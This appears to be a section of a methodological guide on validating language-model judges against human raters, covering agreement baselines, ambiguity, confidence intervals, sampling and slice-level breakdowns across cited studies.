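Suppose each rater gives the majority view on a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both give the majority view or both miss it, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A judge that always gave the majority view would agree with a single rater 90% of the time. A judge that matches the 82% baseline is eight points below that 90% ceiling, and it gives the majority view 90% of the time, as often as each rater does.

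That may be good enough for many purposes, but one rater's mistakes are less dangerous than one judge's. Different raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel when many of them vote. A single judge used in training repeats its mistakes on every answer, and those mistakes may all be in the same direction.

Some published comparisons also favour the judge because they compare it with the majority of several raters, which removes much of the human noise, but compare humans with each other in pairs, which leaves that noise in. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that, when choosing the more persuasive of two arguments, the judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 56% of the time. The same study includes a fairer test, which removes one human and compares how often the judge and that person agree with the remaining raters. The judge did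 at least as well as the person in 84% of these comparisons, so it still performs well under the fairer test.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* reports a kappa of 0.73 between the judge and the majority of four human raters, higher than between any two of the humans. The judge's lead shrinks when it is compared with the raters individually. Its kappa with each was 0.53 to 0.58, and the average between two humans was 0.53. On that comparison, the judge is about as good as another rater, perhaps slightly better.

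*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) shows how much the baselines for judging a scorer can differ. Eighty trained raters scored 140 samples of second-language speech. The average correlation was 0.39 between two raters and about 0.6 between one rater and the consensus. The theoretical maximum for a scorer measured against the consensus was 0.99. A scorer that correlated with the consensus at 0.8 would do much better than a typical rater but still fall well short of the maximum.

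Statistical tests can formalise the comparison between the judge and one more rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator, from a modest set of labelled examples. The procedure was designed for datasets in which the same people label everything. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to datasets in which different items have different raters. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel drops by more than an allowed margin. About 100 items are often enough. A judge that passes can stand in for one rater, but it may still fall short of the ceiling or have a lean.

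### Separating ambiguity from judge error

Ambiguous items account for much of the disagreement in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, even among specialists. For two of the 14 tasks, the researchers asked two or three subject specialists per task to label the ten texts on which 13 models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but 60% on the others. Agreement between models and specialists fell from 90% to 56%. The sample is small, but the pattern also holds in the main data. In the seven tasks with more reliable labels, the models agreed with a coder 89% of the time when two other coders had given a text the same label, and 66% when those two had disagreed.

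So an analyst should not assume that the judge is wrong whenever it contradicts a human label. But ambiguous items can also make a bad judge look good. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Beyond correlation* that validations should report results separately for items people agree on and items they don't. Their clearest case is MNLI, a dataset in which five people per item decided whether one sentence follows from another. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, and the scores are Krippendorff's alpha.

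| MNLI items | Between humans | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five labels the same (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| At least 80% but not all the same (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less than 80% the same (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other only on items where people disagree, and it does worse than people on items with a clear answer, though overall it seems to match them. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any third answer must agree with one of them. Elangovan and colleagues show with simulated data that even random labels can therefore look as good as human ones if enough items are uncertain.

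The comparison on unanimous items is a little unfair to the judge, though. The human score is 1.00 only because the researchers selected items on which all five people agreed. A sixth person would also disagree with them sometimes. As with slicing by difficulty, the remedy is to keep the reference rater out of the group that decides which items are clear. The coder comparison in the political science study works this way.

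Even without a spare rater, near-unanimity among people makes ambiguity an unlikely explanation for any large disagreement between them and the judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.97.

Another test is to clarify the instructions and label the items again. For one task, the political science researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between coders, measured by alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several recent models and the coders reached 0.54 to 0.64. Much of the original disagreement came from the instructions. If people agree with each other after such a revision and the judge still differs from them, the judge is the more likely cause of the remaining disagreement.

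Using several judges can help to find ambiguous items, but their agreement doesn't prove them right. Nguyen and colleagues found that two native speakers disagreed on 27% of the answers on which the study's two judges disagreed, more than eight times the rate on other answers. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the reference answer, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. Running one judge repeatedly is a weaker check. On the MNLI items people disagreed on most, where human alpha was 0.04, repeated runs of Claude 3 Sonnet agreed at 0.93.

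Letting raters say that an item is ambiguous also helps. *BayesJudge* (2026) is a statistical model of human and judge verdicts, designed to separate ambiguity, rater noise and judge bias. In tests on synthetic data, it could recover how ambiguous each item was only if raters could declare ties.

A forced choice can even create a one-sided gap between a judge and people who see an item the same way. Suppose both think a comment could reasonably count as toxic or not. If people tend to choose "not toxic" and the judge tends to choose "toxic", the signed gap will be large. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, using comments whose raters had chosen between "very toxic", "toxic" and a combined option, "not toxic or hard to say". Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge when measured by agreement with the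 majority. But which judge is better depends on what raters meant by the combined option. If none of those who chose it would also have accepted "toxic", Claude would make the same filtering decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% of them would have accepted it, the figures are 55% for Claude and 84% for Mistral Small.

A gap of this kind still matters in training even if neither verdict was wrong, but it calls for a different correction, starting with the response options. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable or adding a "maybe" option, and collecting more than one rating per item. On 30% of items in their simulations, a decision based on one person's rating differed from the one the whole population of raters would have made. Moving from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change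 they tested.

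## How many human labels a slice needs

Agreement measured on a sample differs by chance from what unlimited labels would show. For a slice with n independent items and agreement a, the standard error (the typical size of that difference) is √(a(1 − a)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. With 60 items at 70% agreement, the margin is about 12 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so reducing it to 5 points takes about 323.

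This formula is unreliable for small slices. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets and found that its intervals are too narrow. Even with 100 items, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails near 100%. In the study by Huang and colleagues, two humans agreed on 18 of 20 flattery items, for which the formula gives a range of 77% to 103%. For 20 out of 20, it gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

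(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

Each slice needs its own confidence interval, so a large test set does not make up for small slices. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of personal agents, checked its judge on 48 items, 12 for each of four capabilities. If a judge matches people on 9 of 12 items, the 95% Wilson interval for its agreement rate runs from 47% to 91%.

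The signed gap also has a margin of error. Its standard error is √((d − g²)/n), where d is the disagreement rate, g is the gap and n is the number of pairs. If 18 of 60 pairs are disagreements, of which 14 favour the longer answer and 4 the shorter, the gap is 17 points, with a margin of about 13. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 3.1% of the time (exact test, p = 0.031).

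### Rare slices and stratified sampling

Suppose 2.7% of answers are ethical refusals, where the model declines on grounds of harm or norms. If refusals occur independently within a pair, 1,000 random pairs contain about 53 with exactly one refusal (2 × 0.027 × 0.973 = 5.25%), or fewer if models tend to refuse the same prompts. Collecting 323 such pairs by random sampling would take more than 6,000 labels.

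Stratified sampling avoids this cost. The analyst sorts the unlabelled pairs into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. From a pool of 20,000 pairs, 1,050 of them with one refusal, the analyst might pay for labels on 323 refusal pairs and 677 others. If the judge agrees with people on 30% of the refusal pairs and 84% of the rest, plain agreement in this sample is 67%, which is too low because refusals are overrepresented. Weighting each stratum by its share of the pool restores the headline figure:

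0.0525 × 30% + 0.9475 × 84% = 81.2%

| 1,000 labels | Margin on refusal pairs | Margin on headline agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 12 points | 2.4 points |
| Stratified sample | 5 points | 2.6 points |

The headline figure loses very little precision. Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection gives the same result. Here, a refusal pair counts as 3.25 pairs and any other pair counts as 28. A pair keeps the weight of the stratum it came from, even if a human reader later decides the classifier put it in the wrong slice.

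An analyst can also use strata to make a corrected score more precise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes an algorithm that divides human labels among response types to shorten the confidence interval.

Human labels can't come from complaints, flags or whatever caught a reviewer's eye, because these methods require knowing each item's chance of selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) simulated this problem in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using satisfaction ratings from PRISM. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

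### Pairs that share a prompt, a rater or a model

The margins above assume independent items, but pairs that share a prompt usually aren't independent, since a judge that misreads the prompt may get all of them wrong. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a standard correction called the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. If 60 pairs come from 15 prompts, four from each, and ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 2.2. The 60 pairs give about as much precision as 27 independent ones, and the margin grows from 12 points to 17. Using one pair from each of 60 prompts would require the same number of labels and avoid the problem.

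The analyst can calculate the clustered standard error without estimating ρ. She scores each pair 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, subtracts the slice's average, and adds up the results within each prompt. She then squares these sums, adds the squares across prompts, takes the square root of the total and divides by the number of pairs. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks of model ability. The clustered ones were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times as large, with the biggest increase on a reading test that has many questions about each passage.

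Labels are also clustered by rater. If one person labels the whole refusal slice, you can't tell that person's view of refusals from a fault in the judge. It is better to split each slice among many raters and have each rater label items from several slices. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raises the number of labels needed for a significant result. For one measure on a set of chatbot safety ratings, doing so also raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100.

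Models are the hardest clusters to handle because there are so few of them. A thousand pairs from two models of one family give a precise figure for those two models, but little evidence about the family. The clustered formula does not solve this because it needs roughly 50 clusters. *GYROval* reports that tests at the 5% level give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time when the clusters are 11 to 20 models. Bowyer and colleagues also found clustered intervals unreliable in small samples, and favour a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster.

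### More items or more raters per item

With a fixed number of labels, an analyst can have one person rate each item or several people rate fewer items. Miller's formula for repeated model answers also applies to raters. Let V be the variance between items in the chance that a rater agrees with the judge, and W the average variance between raters on the same item. With N items and K raters each, the variance of average agreement is (V + W/K)/N. If the total number of labels is B = N × K, this equals (KV + W)/B, which increases with K, so one rater per item gives the most precise estimate. For example, if the chance of agreement is spread evenly between 0 and 1, one label on each of 600 items gives a margin of error of 4.0 points, while three labels on each of 200 items give 5.2.

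In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for majority votes, but the opposite one for the spread of opinion. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings. One simulated model answered like the human raters, and another answered with added noise. The researchers looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could tell the two apart at the 5% significance level, trying between 1 and 500 raters per item. The table gives that total and the number of raters per item that worked best with it.

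| Ratings | Matching the majority vote | Matching the spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000, 1 per item | 500, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500, 2 per item | 1,000, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250, 1 per item | 250, 40 per item |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500, 100 per item | 250, 240 per item |

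Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a post about the study, that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary. This advice is about capturing the range of human opinion. To measure how often a judge matches the usual human verdict, they too recommend more items. The question with 12 categories is an exception in the table, but most judge verdicts have only two or three categories. The study is a simulation, which the researchers did not confirm with new ratings. However, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that rating n documents once each gives more stable results than rating half as many twice.

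A slice needs some items with several raters, because with only one label per item you can't measure how often humans agree with each other or tell ambiguous items from judge errors. A sensible design is to collect one label for most items and three or more for a random subset of each slice. Extra raters are also the best use of money when a slice has no more items to label, for example if only 53 refusal pairs exist and nobody can generate more.

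### Testing many slices at once

If an analyst tests 20 slices at the 5% level and the judge has no real weakness in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming independent tests. The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged slices that are false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for every slice tested, including those that will not appear in the write-up.
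2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them from 1.
3. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate q, such as 5%. The threshold for rank k is k × q divided by the number of slices.
4. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
5. Flag that slice and all those ranked before it.

Here are the six smallest p-values from a hypothetical set of 20 slices. The other 14 are all above 0.2.

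| Rank | p-value | Threshold (q = 5%) | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0100 | No |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0125 | No |
| 6 | 0.038 | 0.0150 | No |

Without a correction, the analyst would flag all six. The procedure flags the first three. It flags the second, which misses its own threshold, because the third meets its threshold.

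Holm's method is stricter and limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it would flag only the first slice. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can apply either correction to all comparisons between models, subset by subset.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. Slices often overlap, as when long answers also contain code, and this can make their tests dependent. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version allows for any dependence. For 20 slices, it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. It would also flag only the first slice here.

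A strict correction can be the wrong choice when the judge will be used for training, because a missed weakness may shape the policy, while a false alarm only requires another batch of labels. Screening at q = 20% would flag all six slices in the example, and the analyst could then check each one on new data.

### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

The lowest agreement figure in a table of slices is partly due to chance, as is the largest gap found by an automatic search. If true agreement is 80% in all 20 slices and each has 60 items, the lowest measured figure will still be about 70% on average. A figure of 70% is therefore unremarkable as the lowest of 20, though it would be some reason for concern in a single slice chosen in advance.

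The remedy is again to measure the flagged slice using only fresh labels. If agreement elsewhere is known to be 80% and the slice's true agreement is 70%, about 140 fresh items give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the slice's true agreement is 75%, the same chance of detection requires about 530 items.

When fresh labels are too expensive, partial pooling corrects the estimate using the other slices. It relies on a hierarchical model, which treats the true figures for the slices as draws from a common distribution. The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the slice's own figure and the average over slices, and the weight on the slice's own figure is

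σ² / (σ² + s²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true figures across slices and s is the slice's standard error. For the slice with 60 items at 70%, s is 5.9 points. If the average over slices is 80% and σ is 5 points, the weight is 25 / (25 + 35) = 0.42, and the pooled estimate is 0.42 × 70% + 0.58 × 80%, or about 76%. Its margin is about 7.5 points instead of 12. With 600 items, the weight would be 0.88 and the estimate 71%. In practice, the model estimates σ and the average from the data, which adds some uncertainty.

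Partial pooling can hide a real weakness if a slice is very different from the rest. If the judge agreed with people on 30% of 53 refusal pairs, pooling with the same σ would raise the estimate to 61%. An analyst who has reason to expect such a difference should leave the slice out of the pool or add a term for refusals to the pooling model.

The gain also depends on what other information the statistical model uses. Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 task types from 932 graded questions. Estimating each task type separately gave a typical error of 8.2 points, and pooling towards a common average barely reduced it. Adding data on how difficult the questions were for earlier models cut the error to 6.1 points, and drawing more on related task types cut it to 5.9. For a language-model judge, a comparable predictor could be how often a second model judge disagrees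 with it in each slice, which requires no human labels.

For judges that give marks, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing. In this model, each mark depends on the quality of the text, the severity of the rater, the dimension being marked (such as fluency) and the thresholds between marks. The study fitted the model to marks from eight human raters and 17 judges on 1,600 summaries. Adding a term for each combination of judge and slice to such a model could separate a judge's general severity from its severity in one slice.

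### Testing whether the judge can replace a rater

The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time, compares the judge and that person with the remaining raters, and counts how often each matches them at least as well as the other does. The judge beats the person if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters after a Benjamini-Yekutieli correction.

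When a judge is tested on several slices, Calderon and colleagues recommend applying one correction across all the p-values and reporting a separate result for each slice. With five slices and three raters each, that means correcting across 15 p-values and reporting, for example, that the judge passes in three of the five slices. Their own results varied widely by slice. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour but did poorly on shape. Those models are now old, but a judge can still pass by mostly giving the mark that humans give most often. Human raters gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency, and the only model that passed on consistency was a weak one that also gave mostly top marks.

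*AltRA-Test*, the version for changing sets of raters, can also compare results by rater group. On 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, four models passed when the test pooled all raters. Only one of them passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Testing by group requires at least three labels per item from every group.

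A slice with few labels will usually pass a gap test, which starts by assuming that the judge has no lean, but fail a replacement test, which starts by assuming that the judge is worse than a person. In the *AltRA-Test* simulations, judges that really were better than the human raters passed the replacement test 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. A failure on 30 items is therefore weak evidence against the judge. At 100 items and three raters per slice, testing 20 slices takes 6,000 labels, so most analysts will have to reserve the replacement test for the few slices that matter most.

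## Task type, topic and language

A judge that agrees with people on one task may agree with them much less on another, for three common reasons: the judge may be unable to do the task, the criterion may be subjective, or the two answers may be so close in quality that nobody can reliably choose between them. More than one of these causes can apply to the same slice, and human labels help to tell them apart.

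| Cause | Agreement between two people | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't do the task | High | Does judge-human agreement rise when the judge gets a reference answer or the missing information? |
| The criterion is subjective | Low, even on very different answers | Does agreement rise, among people too, when the instructions are clearer? |
| The answers are close | Low on close pairs, high on others | Does the judge do as well here as elsewhere on pairs with a large quality gap? |

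### Tasks the judge can't do

In an early example from mathematics, the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten questions, each in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it called a wrong answer correct. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers misled it. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, the failures fell to 6, although it often repeated a mistake from the answers it was grading. They fell to 3 when it first solved the problem without seeing the answers and was then given its own solution as a reference. Current models are far better at mathematics, so these rates are out of date, but adding a reference answer is still a useful check, because if it removes most of the errors, the judge was at fault.

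*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a more recent study from September 2026, tested two small models that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges. The models scored 60 answers in each of five task categories on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and the average score from nine human raters.

| Category | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
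|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

These raters agreed almost perfectly with each other, so subjectivity probably doesn't explain the low figures, even for writing. But the study is weak evidence about which tasks are hard for judges in general. With 60 answers, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, and the margin is wider here because the answers come from only 20 questions per category. Both judges did best on factual knowledge, but their order of performance on the other categories differs. Both are old models, and all the answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. If nearly all its answers in a category were equally bad, the correlation there would be low even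 for a good judge.

A capable judge can also fail because it lacks information. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that operate a web browser by looking at the screen. The judge decided whether an agent completed its task, whether it saw the evidence it needed, and whether that evidence supported its final answer, which gave four possible labels. People labelled 126 runs, 42 for each of three task types, and the researchers compared these labels with those of three judges: Qwen3-VL-235B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

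Agreement was 90% to 95% both on tasks that required matching a user's words to a website's labels and on tasks that required working out unstated needs. It was 83% to 86% on tasks that depended on images, icons or layout. For the main judge, Qwen, the gap between label-matching and visual tasks is only four runs (40 of 42 against 36 of 42), which could easily be chance. All three judges did worst on visual tasks, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because they labelled the same runs. The study has no human baseline for the 126 runs.

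The individual errors are more convincing. The judges chose labels using only text that an earlier step had extracted from the screenshots. In one run, an agent recommended a table with a round top and slim legs, as the product photo showed. The extracted text left those details out, so all three judges wrongly rejected the answer. Going back to the screenshots would not have solved the problem, though. Depending on the length of the run, Qwen agreed with people 89% to 97% of the time when it used the extracted text, but only 58% to 72% when it used the screenshots. The input format mattered more than the task type, so an analyst should check what the judge received before blaming the task.

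### Clinical answers in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent breakdown by criterion. Community health workers in Rwanda submitted clinical questions, and language models and clinicians answered them. Six other clinicians and five language-model judges then marked about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The researchers counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if their statistical model gave at least a 95% probability that the judge's average mark was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average.

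The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians' average marks on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, matched them on three, and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight. A judge could match the clinicians' average and still disagree with them about which answers were good, and agreement on individual answers was poor. The average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. The clinicians' own disagreement therefore accounts for much of the low agreement, but the judges also shared a standard that the clinicians did not.

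The clearest failure was on potential for demographic bias. The clinicians marked some answers down for it, but almost every judge gave every answer a perfect score. Combining judges into a weighted panel did not help, since they all made the same error. The judges did not fail in this way on a related criterion, understanding of the local context, so general ignorance of Rwanda does not fully explain the failure. They may not recognise this kind of bias, or they may define it more narrowly than the clinicians do. The study used a simple prompt with no local guidelines or worked examples, and adding some would be a good way to find out which explanation is right. The finding comes from one dataset, and the judges are a generation or more behind current models.

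Other health studies report much better results. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025), the judge GPT-o3-mini marked summaries of clinical notes with an established rubric. Its intraclass correlation with human evaluators, a measure of how closely their marks match, was 0.82. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched clinicians on all 34 criteria tested in its benchmark HealthBench. Williams and colleagues point out that HealthBench's criteria were specific to each case, such as whether the answer names a certain drug and dose, and that the judge only had to mark them as met or not met.

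The three studies use different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the differences between their tasks probably affect agreement too. A judge can check a summary against the notes, and it can check for a named drug by reading the answer, but it has to supply its own standard to decide whether an answer shows demographic bias. "Health" is therefore too broad a slice to have a single agreement figure, and the same is likely true of other topics. An analyst who slices by topic should also slice by what the judge has to do.

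### Criteria on which people differ

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, asked 12 people with a software background to pass or fail 24 explanations of why a program had failed. Three judges (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) marked the same explanations on the same four criteria. The last column of the table shows how often a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the raters.

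| Criterion | Raters pass | Judges pass | Agreement | Agreement if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Explains the causes clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% | 78% |
| Gives usable next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| Is brief | 58% | 90% | 58% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria and less so on brevity, which is more subjective. The second half of this conclusion is well supported. The raters found brevity the hardest criterion to apply, and they were never unanimous about whether an explanation was brief. On average, they split 8 to 4, and two raters agree only 52% of the time on an explanation with that split. Agreement of 58% between a judge and a rater is therefore about what we would expect between two people.

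But subjectivity doesn't explain the signed gap of 32 points on brevity, which exists for all three judges (they passed between 84% and 99%). An analyst who dismissed the slice as subjective because of its low human baseline would miss the gap.

The evidence for the other three criteria is weaker than it looks. A judge that passed every explanation would have matched the raters at least as often as the actual judges did on average. On these criteria, each of the 24 explanations received a pass from at least half the raters, so the sample can't show whether the judges would recognise an explanation that most people reject. Adding answers with known faults before collecting the labels would fix this.

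Judges' leniency towards unnecessary text is one of the few findings that recur across these studies. In the Rwanda study, every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient on whether an answer contained irrelevant content, but the judges showed no such pattern on whether it left out important information. A rubric with a single mark for completeness would not have revealed this difference. The two studies that found this leniency used different domains, scales and raters, and mostly different models.

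### Expert and lay raters

Agreement within a domain also depends on who provides the human labels. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who described their troubles on Reddit. They measured three behaviours: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's own view of who or what was to blame. The judges were Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5. Two clinically trained raters labelled 60 replies, and 94 members of the public rated those 60 and 30 others, with about three people per reply. The figures below are weighted kappas, which count a near miss as partial agreement.

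| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Judge and expert average | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Judge and lay average | 0.40–0.42 | 0.30–0.39 | 0.34–0.40 |
| Lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Both judges look good when experts are the reference, but mediocre when lay raters are. Part of the difference is noise in the lay ratings, since lay raters barely agreed with each other about endorsement (an intraclass correlation of 0.08, where 1 is perfect). They also consistently missed some endorsement. Of 30 cases in which both experts found a form of it, the majority of lay raters caught 18. A judge that caught all 30 would appear to raise 12 false alarms if the lay majority were the reference.

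The expert figures also need caution. Agreement between the experts on endorsement was only 0.40. The judges' higher figures come from a comparison with the average of two experts, so they do not show that the judges beat an expert. Chi and colleagues also used Qwen's own scores to choose replies that covered both low and high levels of endorsement, and a sample with more extreme cases usually gives a higher kappa than a random one.

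The right raters to compare a judge with depend on what the judge is supposed to measure. Lay raters are the natural choice for measuring whether users will find a reply helpful, and they rated replies written in the style of a friend and of a therapist about equally (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). But the friend-style replies contained more endorsement, and a developer who wants to limit endorsement needs labels from people who can recognise it. An analyst should not pool expert labels for some slices with lay labels for others, because the difference between the raters would look like a difference between tasks.

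### Languages and communities

Nguyen and colleagues made the widest comparison across languages, using cultural riddles. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged whether a model had solved a riddle, and native speakers in 57 communities provided human labels. Agreement between judges and people ranged from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan.

Some of this spread may be unrelated to how well the judges know a language. Swahili was among the eight communities whose riddles the models found hardest, with average accuracy between 4% and 14%, and kappa tends to fall when correct answers are rare. For example, a judge that misjudges 4% of correct answers and 4% of incorrect ones has a kappa of 0.92 if half the answers are correct, but 0.81 if only a tenth are. Stratifying one of the test sets by score may have reduced this effect. Human baselines are also incomplete,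 since a second native speaker relabelled answers in only 19 communities.

Lack of local knowledge is still a likely cause of some errors. As this study's earlier figures showed, both judges often rejected valid answers that differed from the reference, such as another accepted name for the same game. A native speaker would recognize the second name, but a judge without that knowledge can only compare the answer with the reference.

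Judges sometimes do better in a language other than English. Williams and colleagues compared the marks for answers in English and in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. In Kinyarwanda, the gap between the judge's and the clinicians' average marks was wider by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude, but narrower by 0.13 for GPT-OSS. The change for Gemini was too uncertain to interpret. GPT-5 was harsher in Kinyarwanda and MedGemma more lenient, so the same language correction would not work for both.

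In the study by Nam and colleagues, all three judges agreed with people more often on Korean tasks (92% to 95%) than on English ones (84% to 90%). The two sets used different websites and tasks, so the gap could come from those differences rather than from the judges being better at Korean. To isolate the effect of language, an analyst needs the same questions and answers in both languages, with labels from raters who are equally qualified in each.

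### Pairs that are close in quality

In pairwise comparison, the gap in quality between the two answers can matter more than the task. As noted earlier, agreement in MT-Bench ranged from 70% to nearly 100% across pairs of models. To test answers with almost no gap, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice and asked GPT-4 to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and in another 30% it favoured whichever answer came first. GPT-4 is an old judge and newer ones may be less sensitive to order, but the effect of closeness isn't limited to weak judges, because people also disagree more about close answers.

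Agreement is higher on unequal pairs partly because the preferred answer is easier to guess, so high agreement there is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. If people prefer the stronger model's answer in 95% of pairs, a judge that always picks that model agrees with them 95% of the time without comparing the answers. The same strategy gives only 50% agreement when people prefer each model equally often.

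This effect can make a judge look bad at a whole category. In the hypothetical example below, the judge is slightly better at coding than at science on both close and unequal pairs. The only other difference is that the coding category has more close pairs.

| Category | Share of close pairs | Agreement, close pairs | Agreement, unequal pairs | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 72% | 97% | 77% |
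| Science | 20% | 70% | 95% | 90% |

Overall, agreement between the judge and human raters is 13 points lower for coding than for science. To remove the effect of different mixes of close and unequal pairs, the analyst calculates agreement separately for each kind of pair, then averages the results using the same weights for both categories. With equal weights, agreement is 84.5% for coding and 82.5% for science. If the gap disappears after this adjustment, the judge needs no special correction for the weaker category; if it remains, the cause is the task or the criterion.

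The measure of how close two models are must not come from the votes under study, for the same reason that the measure of difficulty must not. The analyst can use a separate group of raters, scores from an answer key, or results between the same two models on other prompts in that category. Average win rates against a whole field of models are a poor substitute. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had almost equal average win rates in coding (56.3% and 55.0%), but not in science and technology (76.6% and 52.8%). Zheng and colleagues note that GPT-4 was still clearly better at coding in direct comparisons, and that the averages were close because both models failed some of the hard coding questions.

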